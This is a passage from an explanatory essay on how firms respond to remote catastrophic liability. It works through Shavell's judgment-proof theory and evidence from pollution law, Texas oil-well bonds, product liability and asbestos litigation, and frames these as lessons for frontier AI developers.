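# How firms respond to the remote risk of catastrophic liability: evidence from other industries and what it implies for frontier AI

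## What should a firm do, in theory, about a rare harm that could ruin it?

Accident liability is the law that determines when a person or company that causes harm must pay the victim. It covers, for example, a driver who hits a pedestrian and a drug maker whose product injures patients. These payments, called damages, compensate victims and also give anyone who runs a risky business a reason to make it safer. Since the early 1970s, economists have worked out in some detail when this incentive is strong enough. Their basic result is that a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will spend the right amount on preventing it.

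The result fails when the firm cannot pay. A nuclear accident or a large oil spill can cost more than the company responsible is worth. Such a company has a tail liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm that is very unlikely in any year but very large if it happens. A firm prices a tail liability when it lets the expected cost change what it spends, builds, sells or insures. Whether firms do this is partly a question of theory and partly one of fact. The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines them alongside nuclear plants and oil rigs as possible sources of catastrophic harm to outsiders.

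### How damages are meant to deter

Suppose a firm is considering a precaution, such as a better valve, more frequent inspections, or longer testing before launch. The precaution costs money every year and makes an accident less likely. A firm that expects to pay for accidents takes the precaution if it costs less than the resulting fall in expected damages, which are the probability of an accident multiplied by the amount the firm would have to pay.

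Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School has done much of the work on this subject. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) uses x for spending on safety, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. The best x for society minimizes the total of safety costs and expected harm, x + p(x)h. A firm that pays h after every accident faces the same total, so it chooses the same x. It keeps spending until one more dollar on safety would cut expected harm by only a dollar.

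Courts use two main rules. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. If judges set the standard of reasonable care correctly, both rules lead a solvent firm to take the same precautions, since meeting the standard costs less than paying damages. Under both rules a judge has to measure the harm, but under negligence the judge must also work out what the firm did and what it should have done.

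Strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect a firm's activity (how much of something it does), as distinct from its care (how safely it does it). Shavell (1980) first developed this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Even careful operation leaves some risk. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the resulting harm and takes it into account when deciding how much to produce. A careful firm under negligence pays nothing for that harm, so it produces too much.

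### When the harm is larger than the firm

All of this assumes that the firm can pay. Under limited liability, shareholders, including parent companies, lose at most what they invested. If damages exceed the firm's assets, the victims bear the rest. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so that it faces less than the full cost of the harm.

The standard analysis is Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Its starting point is that someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because either takes everything. In the notation above, the firm replaces the harm h with the smaller of h and its assets, as Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes it. Allowing for the chance that the firm escapes liability altogether, its yearly saving from a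 precaution is:

(fall in annual probability) × (chance of being held liable) × (the smaller of the harm and what the firm can lose)

Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve that chance to 1 in 2,000. This would save society $50 million a year on average, so the precaution is worth buying. But a firm with $10 billion to lose would save only $5 million a year on average, or $2.5 million if it expects courts to hold it liable only half the time. Both amounts are less than the $30 million cost, so the firm would not buy the precaution.

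| Whose saving | Loss counted per disaster | Chance of being held liable | Yearly saving | Worth $30 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | does not apply | $50 million | Yes |
| Firm with $10 billion to lose | $10 billion | 100% | $5 million | No |
| Firm with $10 billion to lose | $10 billion | 50% | $2.5 million | No |
| Firm with $60 billion to lose | $60 billion | 100% | $30 million | Break-even |
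| Firm with $100 billion or more to lose | $100 billion | 50% | $25 million | No |

If liability were certain, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $60 billion at stake. If the firm had an even chance of escaping liability, the break-even figure would rise to $120 billion. That is more than the harm itself, and ordinary damages are limited to the harm, so the precaution would not pay for itself however wealthy the firm was.

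Escaping liability and being unable to pay are therefore separate problems. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw this distinction in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, after economists had used the terms interchangeably for two decades. The two problems also need different remedies. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) point out in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that if injurers escape liability half the time, courts can restore the incentive by doubling the damages for those they catch. But doubling damages that already exceed a firm's assets has no effect, so the $10 billion firm would still save $2.5 million.

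A firm can lose more than the cash it holds. Shareholders who lose a company also lose its future profits, and Shavell notes that injurers take more care where the gains from the activity would also be available to pay damages. A young company with few physical assets and a high market value may therefore have more at stake than its balance sheet suggests. Deterrence depends on how much the owners would lose, regardless of how much of that value victims could collect.

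In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer with very low assets takes no care under strict liability, and above that level care rises with assets. Negligence gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. In the example, if a court would treat the $30 million precaution as reasonable care, a firm without it expects to pay $10 million a year (1 in 1,000 of $10 billion) and a firm with it expects to pay nothing. The precaution is then worth $10 million a year to the firm, twice as much as under strict liability, and the break-even stake falls from $60 billion to $30 billion. This advantage depends on a court being able to identify the right precaution, which is hardest where the technology is new.

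Limited assets also lead firms to do too much of a risky activity. Without the precaution, the business in the example imposes $100 million of expected harm a year, but its owner, with $10 billion to lose, takes only $10 million of that into account. If the business earned $40 million a year before any damages, the owner would run it, although society would be better off if it closed. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

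### Can limited assets make a firm more careful?

Shavell's model treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. But companies mostly buy safety with money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that this difference can reverse Shavell's result, so an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little.

A firm that an accident would bankrupt may spend more on safety than a firm that could pay for all the harm, because money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to collect. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives the simplest account. Each dollar such a firm spends on safety leaves it with one dollar less to hand over after an accident, so the expected cost to the firm is a dollar multiplied by the probability of no accident. If the chance of an accident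 is one in four, the firm bears 75 cents of each dollar and victims bear the other 25. This discount can outweigh the weaker incentive that comes from limited assets.

The discount is very small for rare disasters. In the example, the probability of an accident with the precaution in place is 1 in 2,000, so the discount on $30 million is $15,000. Shavell makes the general point in a footnote, and Trout seems correct to conclude from it that Beard's effect would not offset the judgment-proof problem for catastrophic tail risks.

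A related argument holds even when an accident is very unlikely. Some precautions, like a ship's radar, make an accident less likely, while others, like its lifeboats, make it less harmful. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that a firm which would be insolvent after an accident has no reason to pay for lifeboats, since it loses everything however many people drown. Suppose emergency equipment would cut the harm in the running example from $100 billion to $50 billion. The equipment would save society $50 million a year on average but would save the $10 billion firm nothing.

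A follow-up paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004), finds that such a firm may spend some of the money on prevention, and may even spend more on it than society would want. This can happen however unlikely the accident is, but in the paper's basic model it happens only if the firm's assets exceed the harm that would remain after proper spending on emergency measures. A $10 billion firm might over-invest in prevention if good emergency equipment could have held the damage to $8 billion. If the equipment could only have held it to $50 billion, the firm spends too little on prevention and nothing on the equipment. So Shavell's conclusion still holds for the largest harms, and the shortfall is likely to be worst in measures that limit damage after an accident.

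### What else a firm can do

Buying precautions is one of several ways a firm can respond to a tail liability. The figures below are for the firm with $10 billion to lose, which faces strict liability and is certain to be held liable if the harm occurs. Its expected damages are $10 million a year.

1. Take care. This includes finding out how dangerous the product is. If the annual probability were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, halving it would save the firm $50 million a year and the $30 million precaution would pay. But investigation costs money as well, and Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, show in a model that firms with limited liability investigate less before launching a risky product than society would want. Firms that already suspect a danger investigate more than others, and still too little.
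2. Do less. A company can run fewer plants, drill fewer wells or keep its riskiest product off the market. Expected harm falls, and so does profit.
3. Insure. Full cover for $100 billion at a fair price would cost $100 million a year, of which $90 million would pay for losses that otherwise fall on victims. Shavell shows that a firm concerned only with average profit buys no such cover, and that a more cautious one buys it only if its assets are above some threshold. Insurance can also create moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It raises care only if the insurer can observe precautions and charge accordingly.
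4. Restructure. The firm can move the dangerous operation into a subsidiary that owns, say, $500 million. Expected damages fall to $500,000 a year. It can also borrow heavily against its assets, so that secured lenders stand ahead of accident victims in a bankruptcy. Courts do sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay for its subsidiary, but only in exceptional cases.
5. Leave the market. The hazard goes away if the plant closes. If the firm sells the plant to a smaller company, the hazard stays and the new owner has less to lose.
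6. Lobby for protection. A liability cap, which is a legal limit on what a firm must pay for one accident, would cut expected damages to $1 million a year if the legislature set it at $1 billion.

This firm's cheap responses leave the public no safer. The subsidiary lowers the firm's expected damages by $9.5 million a year, almost twice the reduction from the $30 million precaution, and costs little beyond legal fees. A company can therefore be acutely aware of a tail liability and respond to it rationally without preventing any harm. The arithmetic also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, although managers may have interests of their own.

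Governments can try to stop firms from choosing the cheap responses, but Shavell finds a weakness in each of the main options. Legislators can require financial assurance, meaning a bond, insurance policy or fund held in advance to cover possible damages, but compulsory insurance can reduce care if insurers cannot see what the firm is doing. A minimum asset requirement excludes some firms that should be allowed to operate. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant has expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners willing to pay the full $100,000. Making parent companies or lenders liable works to the extent that they can control the firm. Direct safety regulation requires specific precautions, so its effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows. It also leaves firms doing too much of the risky activity, because a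 firm that follows the rules still pays nothing for the harm that remains.

### Measuring care when disasters hardly ever happen

Rare disasters happen too rarely for researchers to test the theory by comparing how many occur at firms with a lot to lose and at firms with little. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster a year, and the precaution halves that risk. Over 20 years, the group would have two disasters on average if no firm took the precaution and one if they all did. But even if none took it, there would be about a 40 percent chance of one disaster or none. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need roughly 47,000 firm-years of records with the precaution and as many without it, which would take 470 years to collect with 100 firms in each group.

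Researchers therefore count events that happen more often. Toxic emissions are useful because plants produce them continually and often must report them. But a firm can cut routine leaks without doing anything about a valve that fails once in a thousand years. Small accidents, such as minor spills and worker injuries, are more like catastrophes, and they are informative if small and large accidents have the same causes. However, a firm can usually afford to pay for a small accident, so in Shavell's model it has a full incentive to prevent one. A company could have an excellent injury record and still neglect to prevent the accident that would bankrupt it. Outages and emergency shutdowns at power plants indicate how well operators maintain their equipment, but they also cost revenue, so operators have a reason to avoid them apart from liability.

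Reporting also complicates all of these measures. Heavier liability gives a firm more reason both to prevent spills and to hide them, and either response lowers the number of spills in the data.

Corporate form is easier to observe. If small, thinly funded companies become more common in hazardous lines of work after liability rises, owners have probably noticed the liability and arranged to avoid it. That is good evidence that firms take the risk into account, but weak evidence about safety, since a small company may be more careless than the large one it replaced, or may do the same work in the same way with less money to pay damages.

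## Do firms take more care when they stand to lose more?

The better evidence on this question comes from natural experiments, in which a court or legislature changes what some firms stand to lose and leaves similar firms alone. Researchers can then compare the change in the affected firms with the change in the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Simply comparing firms that have a lot to lose with firms that have little won't answer the question, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. A large oil company, for example, has better engineers than a two-person driller as well as more money.

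American pollution law has produced several such experiments, and on the whole they support the theory. Firms pollute more when their owners have less to lose, and firms close to insolvency react most. The results of studies on dangerous products are more mixed. Very little of the evidence concerns disasters, so conclusions about them depend heavily on how far results about landfills and leaking wells apply.

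### Parents freed from a subsidiary's clean-up bill

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owner or operator of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. The average clean-up of a listed site costs $43 million, and some bills exceed what the responsible company is worth. If that company was a subsidiary, whether its parent had to pay used to depend on the region. Some federal appeals courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while others did so only in exceptional cases, when they would pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Since then a parent has had to pay only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting plant.

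In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where parents gained protection with those in regions where parents already had it. Their data covered nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 and came from the Toxic Release Inventory, an EPA database in which plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Many parents owned plants in both kinds of region, so Akey and Appel mainly compared plants with the same parent in the same year. They focused on ground pollution, in landfills for example, because Superfund clean-ups mostly deal with that.

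In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17 percent. A change in local conditions, such as a regional boom, probably does not explain the rise, because it should also have increased emissions at plants with no parent company, and those emissions did not rise. Investors also seem to have noticed the change in the law. Around the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent more than shares in the others, although there was no similar gain on the day of the decision.

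A plant can pollute more because it produces more or because it takes less care. Output and employment at the newly protected plants hardly changed, but abatement fell, meaning that the plants took fewer steps to create less waste in the first place. Plants have to report these steps too, and Akey and Appel found a drop of 15 to 17 percent in changes to the production process, such as modified equipment or better control of chemical reactions. Improvements in operating practice, such as better record-keeping, continued as before. In the terms of the theory, parents reduced care but not activity, and they cut the kind of care that tends to need capital. The data cover how often plants reported these steps but not how much they spent on them, so it is unclear how much money the parents saved.

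A parent company benefits from protection against its subsidiary's clean-up bill only if the subsidiary can't pay the bill itself. Consistent with this, subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers accounted for the rise in pollution, while those with better credit scores showed no reliable increase. Among public companies, parents close to financial distress reacted about three times as strongly as healthier ones. Parents also reacted strongly if they were already paying for clean-ups, or if their executives held pay that becomes more valuable when the share price swings widely. For parents not already paying for clean-ups, the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. Akey and Appel warn that these groups differ in other respects, so the comparisons between them are weaker evidence than the main result.

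The main result has limits too. Plants report their own emissions, but they have little reason to lie because the EPA penalizes false reports, not high ones. The percentages are rough because in nearly 85 percent of the records a plant reported no ground pollution from the chemical in question, so the estimate mixes plants that started dumping with plants that dumped more. A parent company might also have moved polluting work from one region to another without polluting more overall. When Akey and Appel added up each chemical across all of a parent's plants, the increase was about as large as before. When they added up by industry, it was smaller, though they expected that test to understate the effect. Finally, most of the increase was routine disposal, much of it legal. The study covers slow harms that firms may one day have to pay for, but not explosions.

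### Drillers that had to put up money in advance

*Bestfoods* reduced what some owners stood to lose, whereas the Texas legislature increased it for oil and gas operators. A well that has stopped producing needs to be plugged, or it may contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026). Many Texas operators were far too small to pay that. Around 2000, a fifth of the state's operators took in less than $27,000 a year. Such a firm could pump a well dry, go out of business and leave the state with an orphan well, one with no solvent owner to plug it.

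A law of June 2001 required all operators to hold financial assurance. Each had to comply at its next annual license renewal, which fell between March 2002 and February 2003 in a month the state regulator had assigned. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to an operator's finances and safety record, so careless operators now had to pay higher premiums every year.

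*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines what followed. The table shows the share of operators that left the industry each year (March to February), taken from the paper's online appendix.

| Operators by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
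| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

This is close to what the judgment-proof problem predicts. The new rule cost little to firms that could already pay for their wells, and the largest operators carried on as before. The state had been covering part of tiny firms' costs, and many of these firms closed once they had to cover those costs themselves.

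Most of their production continued under other owners. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators passed to an unrelated operator, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. Among the better leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. The buyers were mostly larger firms with better environmental records. Small firms that stayed in business cut their output by about 5 percent when their turn came to comply. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have done more harm than it was worth.

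The rule's environmental effects were large. Before the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells for every lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. The drop was 65 percent when each lease is counted equally, which gives big operators more weight. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 percent. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

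The blowout figure is the most interesting of these because blowouts are the only serious accidents measured, but it is also the least secure. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so the figure compares the whole state before and after June 2001. Better technology or a shift to easier wells could explain some of the drop. Using neighboring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimate to 51 percent, which is still large. The results on exit are firmer because regulators, not firms, chose the renewal months, and the comparison with Louisiana gives much the same answer as the Texas data alone.

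It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from firms taking more care. The operators with the worst records tended to leave, so violations would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits. Groundwater benefits either way, but the cause matters to anyone hoping to repeat the result elsewhere, because replacing small careless operators with large careful ones works only in an industry that has both.

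Bonds also did not end the practice of leaving wells to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, assembled records of hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent change operators in a typical year. Low-revenue wells change hands most often, and they tend to go to firms smaller than the seller. Five years after a sale, a well that has stopped producing is 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that stayed with its owner. Owners choose which wells to sell, so differences between the wells may explain part of this gap. But the pattern is consistent with companies that have money avoiding paying for plugging by selling wells to companies that have none. A bond changes what a firm stands to lose only up to the amount of the bond, and ProPublica, in *The Rising Cost of the Oil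 Industry's Slow Death*, describes state bonds so small that the final owner has little reason to plug the wells to recover the money.

### Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy

A company can usually discharge its debts in bankruptcy, meaning that it no longer has to pay them in full. For years American courts often treated a duty to clean up pollution as one of these debts. But in July 2008 a federal judge ordered the successor to the Apex Oil Company, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1987, to clean up a contaminated site in Illinois at a cost of about $150 million. The government had sued under a law that allowed it to demand a clean-up but not money, so the judge found no debt to discharge. The appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in 2009. A duty of this kind now comes ahead of the lenders' claims.

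Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, examined what companies did next. Firms with operations only in the Seventh Circuit cut their on-site toxic releases by 12 to 30 percent, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*. Many of their lenders also added stricter conditions about toxic waste to their loans. The lenders' role is important because shareholders of a failing company have little left to lose, even under tougher liability. Creditors still have something at stake, and after the Apex ruling they stood to lose more of it if the company left contaminated land behind.

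Ohlrogge's sample had only 55 firms. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, used 563 public companies from across the country, reasoning that government lawyers elsewhere could copy the winning strategy. They looked for effects among companies that were both heavy polluters and relatively likely to default. These companies' bonds lost about 5 percent of their value around the ruling, and their average interest rate later rose by about 28 percent relative to that of lighter polluters. The companies did more to prevent pollution and released less of the chemicals that the law covered, but their releases of other chemicals did not change.

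There are two reasons to be careful with this study. First, the ruling formally bound only courts in the Seventh Circuit, and Starks, commenting on the paper, asked for evidence that the rest of the country had adopted it. Second, the judge ruled seven weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and in the months that followed banks charged weak companies more for many other reasons. Chen and colleagues counted a company as a heavy polluter if it produced more of the relevant waste than the median for its own industry, so a slump in particular industries is unlikely to explain the gap in interest rates. But heavy and light polluters may still have differed in other ways that mattered to lenders in a crisis. The result for chemicals is more convincing than the result for interest rates, because a credit crisis would not explain why companies cut one list of chemicals and not another.

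In other work Ohlrogge followed about 350 companies into bankruptcy. As they approached it, they exceeded their water pollution limits 50 percent more often, and serious violations rose by 80 percent. Once they had filed, pollution returned to its earlier level. According to NYU Law, Ohlrogge's explanation is that control passes from shareholders, who have nothing left to lose, to creditors, who still have a lot at stake. Lack of cash would produce a similar pattern, though. A company that can't pay its suppliers will also put off repairing a water-treatment plant, whatever the liability rules are. Bankruptcy often brings in new money, which could pay for the repair.

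### Strict liability and accidental spills

The studies so far deal mainly with waste that companies disposed of deliberately or wells they abandoned. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, looked at unintended releases, which are closer to the accidents that the theory describes. American states have their own versions of Superfund, only some of which impose strict liability. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe.

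This is the weakest of the pollution studies, because states choose their own laws. A state may adopt strict liability because it has a lot of spills, and a simple comparison would then make the rule look useless or even harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001) state that the reduction appears only when the statistical model allows for the influence of spills on the choice of law. Allowing for this is reasonable, but the result then depends on having modeled the states' decisions correctly. Those decisions were not random. Alberini and Austin, in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, suggest that states saw strict liability as better suited to industrial waste than to mining pollution, and that some states may have held back to avoid discouraging business.

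The more useful finding is that, in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Alberini and Austin suspect that these firms had specialized in risky work because their lack of assets partly sheltered them from liability. Strict liability on its own creates an incentive to shift risky work to firms that can't pay. As in Texas, requiring every firm to show it can pay moves that work back to firms that can.

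### When more liability makes people less safe

All the victims in these studies were outsiders who lived near a plant or drank the water. Customers, by contrast, can take their own precautions and may lose something valuable if a product disappears.

American manufacturers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for the near-collapse of their industry in the 1980s, when Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes. In 1994 Congress ended most of the manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compared accident rates as planes passed the age limit and found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14 percent when liability ended. Owners who could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

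Helland and Tabarrok measured the care taken by pilots. The planes had left the factory at least 18 years earlier, and manufacturers could do little to them by then, so the result doesn't show that manufacturers are equally careful with or without liability. It is a sound objection to the idea that more liability always means fewer accidents, but it applies where the victim has some control over the risk, and the neighbors of a chemical plant have very little.

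Firms that stand to lose more may also stop selling a product, as some suppliers of medical implant materials did. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon supplied by DuPont. The implants broke down in patients' bodies and Vitek went bankrupt. The patients then sued DuPont, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of its material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but still had to fight them. Silicone breast implants led to a much larger wave of lawsuits at about the same time. By the early 1990s DuPont and other large suppliers had stopped selling materials for permanent implants or had severely restricted them. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers.

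*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the suppliers' risk rose. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own research on these materials showed no significant decline, which makes sense because implants had been a negligible part of their business. DuPont lost little by leaving the market, and patients and device makers bore most of the losses. The episode also shows that when the company that caused the harm can't pay, claims go to the nearest solvent company in the supply chain.

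More liability may therefore help up to a point and do harm beyond it. Viscusi's review, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), describes his work with Michael Moore, which found that higher liability costs were associated with more product research when costs were low and less when they were very high. Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. The review also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked state limits on lawsuits to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, between 1981 and 2000. States chose whether to pass these limits, as they did with strict liability for spills, so the estimate deserves some caution.

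### From leaking wells to disasters

There is some reason to apply these results to disasters. In Shavell's model, a firm's care depends on the size of the harm relative to what the firm can lose. A $100,000 plugging job is ten times what a driller with $10,000 can lose, the same ratio as a $100 billion disaster to a company with $10 billion. Texas drillers whose plugging costs exceeded what they could lose behaved much as the model predicts. The parent companies in the *Bestfoods* study also responded to a fairly remote risk. Their new protection would matter only if a subsidiary could not pay for its own clean-up, and only about 1 in 500 of the plants went out of business in a given year.

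But these were familiar costs. Every well needs plugging eventually, so the only uncertainty is who will pay. Clean-ups are common too. In 1997, 48 percent of the public companies that Akey and Appel checked were paying for one. American accounting rules require a company to record a future clean-up cost if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year meets neither condition, so its cost does not appear on the balance sheet. Managers who respond to a liability they see in the accounts every year may not respond to one that isn't recorded there.

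The size of the response won't carry over to disasters either. More liability changes a firm's behavior only if it makes some precaution worth buying that wasn't before. For routine pollution, there are thousands of possible improvements at every price, so even a small change in the law makes some of them worthwhile. There may be only a few ways to make a disaster less likely, all of them expensive. The firm in the earlier example could lose $10 billion, and a $30 million precaution would halve its 1 in 1,000 risk of that loss. If a new law doubled what the firm could lose, the precaution would save it $10 million a year instead of $5 million, and the firm still wouldn't buy it. The "5 to 9 percent" figure therefore doesn't measure how much safer a nuclear plant or an oil rig becomes when its owner has more at stake.

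In study after study, the firms that responded were near insolvency, and healthy firms barely changed their behavior. None of these studies tests whether any company would behave like a failing subsidiary if the possible harm were large enough. It might, since in both cases someone else pays for most of the harm. But firms close to bankruptcy are short of cash and have few future profits to protect. A thriving company that a remote disaster would destroy has money for safety and a great deal to lose, even if much less than its victims.

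Firms that stand to lose more probably also take more care to prevent disasters, at least through precautions that also prevent ordinary accidents. The drop in Texas blowouts gives some support for this. But Texas could demand bonds that covered a useful part of the harm, and larger operators were ready to take over the wells. Neither is possible when the harm exceeds the assets of the biggest firms in the industry.

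DuPont comes closest to the kind of company that the theory of tail liability describes. It was large, solvent and profitable, and it faced possible claims far larger than its earnings from the product. It responded by leaving the market, but only after the lawsuits had begun.

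## What did asbestos makers and other firms facing slow-developing disease do?

DuPont stopped selling implant materials within a few years of the first lawsuits, but a firm whose product causes a slow-developing disease may sell it for decades before anyone sues. The delay between exposure and the harm that leads to claims, called latency, is commonly 15 to 50 years for asbestos, a fibrous mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings and cement. White, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, describes asbestos claims as the largest personal injury litigation in American history by number of plaintiffs, number of defendants and cost.

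Companies facing asbestos and similar claims responded to the liability mostly by changing who would pay, how much and when. There is far less evidence that it led them to protect anyone.

### What the manufacturers knew

Asbestos dust scars the lungs, a condition called asbestosis. The dust can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs and other organs. Doctors had described asbestosis by the 1920s. In 1930 British government investigators reported that about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they examined had asbestosis, and Britain introduced dust controls the following year.

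In 1933 the directors of Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, settled 11 lawsuits by its workers for about $30,000, on condition that the workers' lawyer bring no more. Two years later the president of another manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The lawyer agreed. The two companies and several others then paid a laboratory in New York State to study asbestos in animals, under an agreement that let the companies decide what it could publish. By 1943 the laboratory's director had found tumors in mice that breathed the dust. The results came out in 1951 without the cancer findings. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early asbestosis, as long as they could still do their jobs.

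In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, published studies showing very high rates of asbestosis and lung cancer among insulation workers, most of whom had never worked in an asbestos factory. Johns-Manville began putting warnings on its insulation that year.

Legal liability came later still. Under workers' compensation, employers pay fixed benefits for job-related injuries regardless of fault, and workers generally can't sue their employer. An insulator employed by a building contractor could sue the manufacturer of the insulation, but few had tried and fewer had won. That changed in 1973 with *Borel v. Fibreboard*. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him, and ruled that a manufacturer must know what an expert on its product would know.

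A manager in 1935 therefore had little reason to expect damages on the scale that eventually arrived, so asbestos is a poor test of how firms treat liability that is already clear in law. But the letters show that managers took the threat of claims seriously and responded by limiting what workers, doctors and courts could find out. Firms with limited liability investigate dangers too little in the model by Poggi and Strulovici, whereas the asbestos manufacturers did investigate but kept control of the results. Secrecy lowered their chance of being held liable and cost almost nothing, while dust control and warnings would have cost money and sales. The secrecy backfired after plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the letters in the late 1970s, and juries that saw them awarded punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish. By then more than 40 years had passed, and the company had different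 managers and mostly different shareholders.

### Why a long delay weakens the incentive

In the formula given earlier, a firm's saving from a precaution depends on its chance of being held liable and on how much it can lose, and a long delay between exposure and disease reduces both.

Consider a factory worth $50 million that earns $8 million a year for 20 years. Its dust will cause $500 million of disease, and all the claims will arrive in year 30. To cover them, the owner would need to save $9.3 million a year for those 20 years at 5 percent interest, which is more than the factory earns. The owner should control the dust or close the factory. But if the company pays out each year's profit as a dividend, its shareholders collect $160 million, and in year 30 the victims can take only the factory. Creditors can sometimes recover assets that a failing company gave away, but usually only if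 they sue within a few years.

At a 5 percent discount rate, an owner who expected to pay the whole $500 million bill in year 30 would close the factory, because the bill is worth $116 million today and the factory's profits are worth only about $100 million. Discounting becomes a problem if managers use too high a rate. At 15 percent, a return that some companies demand from new projects, the same bill counts as less than $8 million.

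Share prices could in principle correct part of this. If investors know about future claims, the shares fall at once, and today's owners can't escape the loss by selling. Investors did react when the law on parent companies changed in 1998. But share prices can reflect a hazard only if investors know about it, which gives managers another reason to hide it. A share price also can't fall below zero, however large the claims are.

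When a disease develops slowly, the firm that caused it is less likely to be held liable, because witnesses die and employers throw away records. A worker with lung cancer also has to show what caused it, and may have smoked or handled five manufacturers' products over a career.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that large damages give a firm a strong reason to avoid paying, and the long delay gives it many ways to do so. Financial assurance could prevent some of this if firms had to set money aside while they were still producing, as the Texas drillers did. But a regulator can only demand a deposit for a hazard it knows about. Regulators know that an oil well will need plugging, but in the 1940s some of the best evidence that asbestos caused cancer was in a laboratory report that the manufacturers controlled.

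### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy and the trusts

After *Borel*, claims multiplied. By August 1982 Manville (formerly Johns-Manville) faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. It forecast a total cost of about $2 billion, against a net worth of about $1.1 billion. It was still profitable enough to pay its ordinary bills, but it filed for bankruptcy on August 26.

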